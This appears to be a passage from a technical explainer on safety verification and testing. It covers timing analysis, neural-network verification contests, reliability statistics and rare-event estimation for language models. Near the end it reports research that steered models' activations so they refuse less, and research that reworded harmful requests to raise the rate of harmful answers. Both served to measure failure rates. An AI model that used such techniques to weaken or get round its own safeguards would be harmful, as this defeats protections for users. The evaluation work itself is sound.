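Engineers who time the program only on a warm engine will measure 3 milliseconds. A measured time can be shorter than the worst case but never longer.

Static analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time from its code and a model of the processor, without running the program. A simple analysis adds the slowest time for each step and gets 9 milliseconds, which exceeds the deadline. No run takes that long, because some steps are slowest when the engine is cold and others when it is hot. The engineers can analyse the three temperatures separately and get the true answer of 6 milliseconds, instead of buying a faster processor they don't need.

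Real processors widen the gap between the two bounds. A program runs faster when its data are already in a small, fast memory called a cache. The analysis has to assume the slow case unless it can prove that the data are in the cache, but the tests may have run mostly with the data there.

### Searching for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong after someone has changed it slightly, although the network got the original right. To make "slightly" exact, researchers usually choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and allow every part of the input to change by up to that amount. For an original input $x$, the allowed inputs form the perturbation set

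$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Researchers often call this set a ball, although its shape is a box. Colour values in a digital picture run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. An $\varepsilon$ of 2/255 therefore lets each value move by two steps in either direction. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the set around it can contain

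$$5^{3072} \approx 10^{2147}$$

pictures, which a person could hardly tell apart.

Nobody can try every picture in the perturbation set, but a computer can calculate the network's gradient at any picture. The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would bring the network closer to an error and how quickly. A gradient search repeatedly changes the picture a little in the harmful direction while keeping it inside the perturbation set. Varga's search for the worst flight conditions worked in much the same way, and both searches can stop short of the worst point.

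If a search finds no error, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Many proposed defences against adversarial examples survived one search and failed the next. Some had only made the gradient useless to the search. For example, if a network's output is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction, but the errors are still there. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero with searches that need no gradient.

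Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a network that resists a quick attack may fail against one that uses more computation, and that a defence can look strong because its inventor programmed the attack badly. They helped create CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, to prevent such programming errors. They claim that high accuracy against one of these attacks shows conclusively that a defence is strong. This goes too far by their own argument, because even a perfectly programmed attack gives only a lower bound on the number of failures.

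An unsuccessful search for errors does not prove that there are none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 problems from an annual contest between verification programs, some with errors that the designers had deliberately hidden from gradient search. SuperSimple, a basic program that looks for errors only by gradient search, found none. The contest's winner found errors in 45 of the problems. Because these networks were built to defeat gradient search, the result is little evidence of how often it fails on ordinary ones.

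### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is very common in real networks. It passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output here is the absolute value of $x$, so its true maximum is 1.

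A test at $x = 0.5$ gives an output of 0.5, which is a lower bound on the maximum. A gradient search that starts there moves right until it reaches $x = 1$ and finds the true maximum. If the output were $h_1 + 2h_2$, the same search would still stop at $x = 1$, where the output is 1, and would miss the output of 2 at $x = -1$. This is why searches usually restart from many different points.

The simplest way to get an upper bound is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but twice the true maximum, because the method allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1, which cannot happen. The simple timing analysis similarly allowed an engine to be both cold and hot.

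Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. The maximum over the whole range is therefore exactly 1.

A third method replaces each neuron's upper limit with a straight line. Over the whole range from −1 to 1,

$$h_1 \le \frac{1 + x}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1 - x}{2}.$$

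Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without any splitting. The lines give a tighter bound than intervals because they preserve the relation between each neuron and the input. In a larger network the lines rarely fit so well, and the error tends to grow from layer to layer. The best current programs therefore use lines to calculate their bounds and split where the bounds are too loose.

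### Branch and bound

Computer scientists call the combined procedure branch and bound. To check whether an output can exceed a limit, a program does the following:

1. It searches the region for an input that exceeds the limit, and stops if it finds one.
2. It calculates an upper bound for the region. If the bound is within the limit, the region is safe.
3. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

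The program can split an input's range, or it can split on a neuron by handling the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, and standard methods can find the maximum. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

No known method avoids this kind of growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can encode a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of a list of conditions, each of which names three yes-or-no statements and requires at least one to be true. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check a condition:

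$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result is 1 if any of the statements is true and 0 if none is. The network replaces $q$ with $1 - q$ where a condition needs a statement to be false, and adds the results for all the conditions. With $n$ conditions, the total can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. (The full proof adds neurons that keep each input very close to 0 or 1.)

A method that could quickly find the maximum of every ReLU network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, along with thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. This limits what a program can guarantee for all networks, but the maximum of a particular network may still be easy to find. In the 2026 contest, four programs solved all 100 problems in a set built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 statements.

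### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and his colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on a real design, ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for certified aircraft computers. They then replaced the table with 45 small trained networks that took up less than three megabytes.

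Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its outputs are scores for five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Developers had earlier tested versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out errors on inputs they had not simulated. Katz and colleagues instead checked ten properties over whole regions of the input space.

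| Property | Networks | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: "clear of conflict" never wins if the other aircraft is directly ahead, in two situations | 42 each | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
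| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 hours |
| 7: a strong turn never wins if the vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8: after "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of computing, excluding time spent on the five it could not finish. It needed far fewer splits than the theoretical maximum, averaging about 37,000 per network for property 1. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the tighter bounds often fixed the rest as on or off.

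Reluplex found counterexamples to two properties, with different consequences. For property 8, it found an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same kind of disagreement, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but in this case the property was wrong, which a person had to decide. The researchers judged the failures acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so they might continue to recommend a turn even when the other aircraft was far away.

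The researchers also checked how far they could change each of five inputs before the advice changed. For the first input, they found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025, so the exact limit lies in between. The time needed grew steeply with the distance. For another input, a proof took six seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

### Verification in 2026

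The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy benchmark. At VNN-COMP 2026, which Ladner and colleagues describe, three programs solved all 186 cases in a slightly longer list of the same properties, within the limit of 116 seconds per case. The winner proved many of them in about two seconds. Newer computers with graphics processors account for some of the improvement, and better bounds for much of the rest.

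The organisers ran 13 programs on rented computers of equal cost. The main track contained 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It left the other 209 (6.2%) unsolved.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by the winner |
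|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

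The overall unsolved share depends heavily on which problems people submit. Nearly a third were about tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share rises to 9.1%. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the problems with transformers and mid-sized image classifiers, had removed cases that a basic method could prove, so the programs would probably solve more cases on randomly chosen pictures.

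A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers in the contest, but some of its verification problems involved changing only a single pixel. Transformers are difficult to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products badly. The contest's transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

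Training a network with verification in mind can make proofs easier. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, tested six such networks on 10,000 images each, allowing α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives his results for two networks that sort small images into ten classes, with changes of up to 2/255.

| Network | Correct on the original | Proved correct on the whole perturbation set | Undecided |
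|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

For the standard network, the share of pictures that no allowed change can cause it to misclassify is between 66.0%, if every undecided picture has an adversarial example, and 72.6%, if none does. For the wider network, the share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The standard network has the higher proven lower bound, but the wider network may be more robust.

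### Beyond small changes to known pictures

A proof about one perturbation set covers very little of what a camera can see. If the sun comes out and every colour value rises by 20 steps, a person sees the same scene, but the new picture is far outside a set that allows changes of at most two steps. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that researchers choose small sets because people agree that every picture in them should have the same label. The region where the label should stay the same is much larger and has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to write down. Proofs around a million known pictures might still not cover the next one, even one from well within the operational design domain.

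The programs soon fail as the range of allowed changes widens. One contest problem set used traffic signs and allowed changes of up to 15 steps. The winning program found errors in 36 of the 45 cases, and no program proved any property. Even realistic changes can be tiny. Another problem set, based on a robot's view of a room, allowed the camera to move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best programs solved 99 of its 100 cases.

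Another way to describe a set of pictures for verification is to put a second network, which generates pictures, in front of the network under test. In a benchmark about an aircraft taxiing under camera control, the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. A verification program can then check whole ranges of position and heading, and nine programs reportedly solved all 60 cases. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce but no others, so it doesn't cover worn runway markings if the generator never produces them.

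Other researchers work with state variables instead of images and verify a controller over its entire range of states. A benchmark called cersyve combines a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a safety certificate in one network. The certificate should show that the machine satisfies its safety limits and never leaves the safe states once it is in them. Three programs solved all 12 cases, proving six certificates and finding faults in the other six. These are worst-case results over a complete, bounded set of states, but the machines had only two to six state variables, and the proofs apply to a real machine only to the extent that its model is accurate.

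This is harder to do with sentences, because rewording one does not correspond to a small numerical change. The contest's sentence classifiers check, for instance, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the designers used a language model to turn it and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box that contained them all. The winner proved that the classifier gave the right answer throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found errors in the other 662. Neither result carries over directly to sentences, because an error may be at a point that no sentence produces and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also do not cover the language model, which is much larger than the classifier.

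### Writing down the property

A program can only prove a property that someone has written down, which may not be the one that matters. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties states that two aircraft will not collide. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of how aircraft move when they follow the system's advice, which could connect the networks' scores to collisions.

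Some useful properties compare two inputs, such as the property that no small change *anywhere* in the input space greatly changes the output. Reluplex could check this by running two copies of a network, but this doubled the number of neurons and worked only on small networks. Until 2026, the standard language for contest problems could not express a property that used a network more than once. A new version of the language can, and every benchmark in the main track is now available in it.

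A better specification language doesn't help if nobody knows what to specify. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary software and hardware can be extremely reliable because engineers have specifications to build and check them against. They consider such reliability unlikely for machine learning, partly because it lacks those specifications.

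### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In a common 32-bit format, 100 million plus 1 is stored as 100 million. A network that adds the two and then subtracts 100 million should output 1, but the computer gives 0. A correct proof that the output is always at least 1 would therefore not hold for the network as it runs. Real networks seldom mix numbers of such different sizes, but millions of small rounding errors can push an output past its limit when it is already very close.

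The verifier built by Katz and his colleagues also used rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error regularly and restarted from the original equations if it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two programs could give opposite answers to the same problem and both be right under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another program's proof only if it broke the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues accept that the verdict on a borderline case may still change on another computer. PyRAT, which came third, can account for rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

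Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. The organisers penalised the winner for one wrong or unsupported answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94. They found no such answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI programming tool.

But a proof that draws no penalty may still be wrong. The organisers accept a program's claim that a property holds unless another program finds a counterexample. SobolBox only samples and searches, and it reports that a property holds if it finds no counterexample. Its developer says these verdicts are not proofs, yet SobolBox received full marks on two problem sets. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner solved. No other program refuted them, but the designers had already removed most of the pictures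 with errors that a search could find, so a false proof would have been hard to expose.

Designers now know the answers to some contest problems in advance, so they can identify false proofs directly. The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so engineers would need to trust less code.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that such improvements will be enough for complex systems in open environments. In 2023 they thought it unlikely that formal methods would scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons. The VGG-16 results weaken that objection for small changes to images. They also argue that researchers find failures in machine learning models so easily that a perfect model probably doesn't exist for most real tasks. If so, even a much faster verifier will usually return a counterexample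 when given a realistic property and set of inputs. They propose instead a statistical guarantee that bounds how often the system fails.

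## Estimating rare failures by sampling and simulation

Testers can get a statistical guarantee about the average failure rate by drawing conditions at random from the distribution $D$ that they expect in use and counting the failures. This works without dividing up the input space or understanding the system's internals. However, testers must know $D$, and they need a very large number of tests if the permitted failure rate is low.

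### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability $p$, and the tests are independent. It passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see $n$ passes can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

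$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 passes in a row, the failure rate is at most about 1%, by the same calculation that gave 299 test drivers. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new system and strictly have to start counting again.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. A system would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to support the aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 342 years. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes flies 90 million hours in its working life, so even if it had no failures, that would only show a rate below about $3.3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which is 33 times the limit.

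### Life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this arithmetic and rejected both.

Reliability growth models extrapolate from the record of past failures. The time between failures tends to lengthen as engineers find and fix faults, and the models project this trend forward. Butler and Finelli found that such models still require an excessive amount of testing.

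The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. If one version fails once in 10,000 hours, another fails once in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of about $10^{-9}$ per hour. But the teams may make errors on the same difficult cases. If one in 100 failures of the better version coincides with a failure of the other, the joint rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour, and testers would need about 30 million hours to rule that out. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

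Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a numerical requirement calls for a rigorous demonstration, and that manufacturers of the most critical software do not usually supply one. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the $10^{-9}$ requirement had prompted the 1993 paper.

Prior beliefs do little to help if they are vague. Suppose testers begin by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ passes in a row, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of

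$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

that the next $m$ tests will also pass. If $m$ equals $n$, this is about one half, so a year of perfect operation supports roughly an even chance of another perfect year.

Testing can still measure the reliability of software with an easier target. At $10^{-4}$ failures per hour, testers need 30,000 hours, which 50 copies running at once can complete in 25 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He therefore expects standards to leave quantification out of their objectives, which means that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

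### Miles driven by automated cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, their makers would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

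Makers can learn about more common harms much sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That distance is too short to learn much about deaths. Human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than them would have a better than even chance of causing none. Waymo also updated its software during those miles, so adding them together assumes that no update made the cars less safe.

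### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have evidence about a critical system beyond its test record. They may have proved some of its properties or built it to a strict standard. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Littlewood, Strigini and others, lets an assessor use this evidence without specifying a complete prior distribution. The assessor states one belief, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

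Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a system fails at most $10^{-10}$ times per hour, and the goal is $10^{-9}$. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% at exactly $10^{-10}$ and the other 10% just above $10^{-9}$, where a system that misses the goal is hardest to expose. After $t$ hours without failure, the confidence that the system meets the goal is

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-10^{-10}t}}{0.9\,e^{-10^{-10}t} + 0.1\,e^{-10^{-9}t}}.$$

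This reaches 95% after about 830 million hours. The prior belief reduces the required testing by nearly three-quarters, but 830 million hours is still 95,000 years. With a goal of $10^{-4}$ and a prior belief in $10^{-5}$, the same calculation gives 8,300 hours instead of 30,000, which could determine whether a test programme is affordable.

The method is conservative about everything except the 90% figure, which someone has to justify. Completing the 71 objectives of DO-178C, for example, doesn't produce such a figure.

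### Three questions for a simulator

A simulator can run much faster than real time and reproduce as many crashes as necessary. It also lets testers choose the *disturbances*, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles, instead of waiting for bad ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three goals that testers may have when using a simulator. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances and $p(x)$ its probability in use.

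- **Falsification:** find any $x$ that makes the system fail.
- **Most-likely failure:** among all the $x$ that make it fail, find the one with the highest $p(x)$.
- **Failure probability:** estimate the total probability of all the $x$ that make it fail.

Finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the overall failure probability can give very different results. Suppose a system has one failing sequence of probability $10^{-7}$ and 10,000 others of probability $10^{-8}$ each. Falsification may return any of these sequences. The most likely failure has a probability of $10^{-7}$, but the system fails about once in 10,000 runs, a thousand times as often as that one sequence occurs.

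Testers usually guide the search with an objective function that measures how close a run came to failure. For two aircraft, they often use the distance at closest approach and search for runs that make it smaller.

These methods treat the system as a black box and observe only its behavior. A search that finds no failures raises confidence in the system, but quantifying that confidence requires knowing how the samples were chosen.

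### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that score higher. Here the actions are disturbances, and the score at each step is the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the sequence with the highest total score is the most probable one that causes a failure.

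Suppose a drone crashes after either five moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, or one violent gust with a probability of 0.0001. The moderate gusts score $5 \ln 0.1 \approx -11.5$ and the violent one scores $\ln 0.0001 \approx -9.2$. The program should therefore select the violent gust, which is ten times as likely as the five moderate ones.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They searched for the likeliest encounters ending in a near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues define as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They also ran the prototype alongside an older system to find encounters that only one of the two handled safely. Engineers can use these results to decide what to fix first, but the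 results don't give a failure rate, and the ranking of encounters by likelihood is only as accurate as the model of how pilots and aircraft behave.

### Adversarial search and the worst case

Many engineers believe that adversarial tests, which concentrate on dangerous situations, speed up testing and guarantee safety in the worst case. According to *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), this belief rests mostly on intuition and on experience with particular robots.

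If several test methods cover the same conditions and differ only in how they sample them, they are provably equally efficient on average across all possible systems. With four conditions that can each pass or fail, for example, there are 16 possible systems. Whatever order a tester uses, the first test finds a failure in eight of them. The second test finds the first failure in four more, the third in two and the fourth in one. The remaining system has no failures.

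The theorem averages over every possible system, weighting each equally. Weng and colleagues defend this by arguing that testers of a black box know nothing about what is inside. But in almost all of these systems, behavior under one condition is unrelated to behavior under the next, whereas real machines obey physics. A test pilot starting to investigate spins, for example, knows that an aft load is usually worse. Such knowledge can still be useful, but the theorem implies that an adversarial test is faster only if its designer has guessed correctly where the system is weak, and a guess based on one robot may be wrong for another.

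Some adversarial tests also react to the system, for instance by steering another vehicle towards it, so different tests reach different conditions. Engineers often rank these tests by the other vehicle's speed or acceleration. Weng and colleagues show that a robot can pass a more aggressive test and still be unsafe in a gentler one. For example, an automated car might brake for a vehicle that swerves into its lane but overlook one that drifts in slowly.

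The belief does not hold in general, because an adversarial search gives only a lower bound. Weng and colleagues propose estimating the set of states in which a robot is probably safe against one particular way of testing it, and the probability that this estimate is right, so their result is also a statistical claim.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure probability, testers can make failures common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. They draw each $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ that favours failures, and weight it by how much rarer it is in use:

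$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\ell(x_i),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. Its average over many repetitions is exactly the true failure probability, provided that $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur.

Suppose a drone crashes only if a strong gust and a sensor fault occur on the same flight, each with an independent probability of 0.001. The true crash probability is one in a million. In the simulator, testers raise both probabilities to 0.5, so a quarter of flights crash. Each crash gets a weight of

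$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^2 = 0.000004.$$

If 250 of 1,000 simulated flights crash, the estimated crash probability is $0.25 \times 0.000004 = 10^{-6}$, with a standard error of about 5% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need more than 300 million flights to reach the same precision.

Suppose the drone also has an unknown software fault that crashes one in 10,000 flights with no gust and no sensor fault. The true crash probability is about $10^{-4}$. Only a quarter of the simulated flights are free of both disturbances, so 1,000 flights have a 97.5% chance of missing the fault. The testers would then report one in a million with a small margin of error, which is 100 times too low. In the other 2.5% of cases, a single such crash has a weight of about 4 and raises the estimate to about 0.004, which is 40 times too high. The errors cancel on average over many repetitions of the test,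 but a team that runs it once will get an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

### Rare outputs of language models

Testers of a language model first have to describe the distribution of its inputs exactly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, chose eight simple distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, in which each *token* (a word or piece of a word) was independent of the others. They estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token, using three very small models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

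Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution to learn these probabilities. They allowed the methods under test only 65,536 runs, too few for the target token to appear even once under ordinary sampling in most cases. A sample of that size cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of method. Its importance sampling methods use the model's gradients to find inputs that favour the target token. Its activation extrapolation methods work from activations, the numbers computed inside the model, and don't need to find any such input. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Assuming the parts are independent, this turns 65,536 recorded sets into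 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. A simpler extrapolation that fitted a bell curve was barely better than always giving the same answer. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling has to find a failing input, which is sometimes practically impossible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, no practical search could find an input that gives a particular result, yet the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

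The ranking also depended on how they scored the methods. Their score becomes infinite if a method estimates zero, as importance sampling often did, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers of a real system would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the score with one that gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty, so it needs no such adjustment.

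They also tried multilevel splitting on the same models and inputs. The program starts with many sets of internal numbers, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the selection. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

No method was best under every score. When overestimates and underestimates by the same factor were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's original score, for example, gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A safety assessor might well prefer QLD's bias, though it was largest for the rarest outputs.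 Splitting draws from a fitted distribution that treats the internal numbers as independent, a weak assumption that led to some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings.

Even the reference values are uncertain for the smallest probabilities, because an output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

### Rare answers to a fixed request

Whether a chatbot fails usually depends on its whole answer, which is partly random because the model samples its words. Angell and colleagues found harmful answers by repeating requests 10,000 times, then looked for a way to measure how often each request produces a harmful answer with less computation. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which made it refuse less often. They sampled answers from a mixture of the safe and unsafe versions,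 had another model judge them, and applied importance weights to correct for sampling from the mixture.

The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near $10^{-4}$, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably include no harmful answer. The method needs access to the model's weights, and errors by the judge make the estimate wrong however many answers are sampled. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

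They then had a language model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. The researchers could not check the lower figure independently, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm a probability that small. But they did confirm by ordinary sampling that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. An exact estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another.

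Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare outputs without building an unsafe model. Their program cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, keeps or rejects the result according to a rule that favours extreme answers, and then corrects for the bias. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, given one fixed opening about a rhinoceros. With about 400 million generated tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach with the same number of tokens. Doubling the length of the runs sometimes changed the estimates for the rarest texts by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

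Readability suits this method because it varies smoothly, and the program can tell whether one text is harder to read than another. A harmful answer may appear without any such gradual change, in which case testers have to invent a substitute measure that rises as the model gets closer to producing one.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Developers may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the most dangerous tested requests to estimate how dangerous the worst of the later ones will be. The method measures the probability $p$ that the model misbehaves on each tested request, which is informative even if the model behaved well every time it was sampled. It then plots $-\ln(-\ln p)$ against the logarithm of how rare such a request is, fits a straight line to the ten requests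 with the highest $p$, and extends the line to rarer requests.

The table gives an invented example in which $-\ln p$ halves each time the requests become ten times rarer.

| Requests at least this dangerous | $-\ln p$ | $p$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 | Forecast |

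A developer who tried each of the 1,000 tested requests once would probably see no failure, but should expect a set of 100,000 requests to include at least one that causes a failure about one time in seven when it is tried.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. But it applies only far enough into the tail, and the developer can't be sure that ten requests out of a thousand are far enough.

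Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output, usually one specific sentence, among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, versus 72% for the standard curve.

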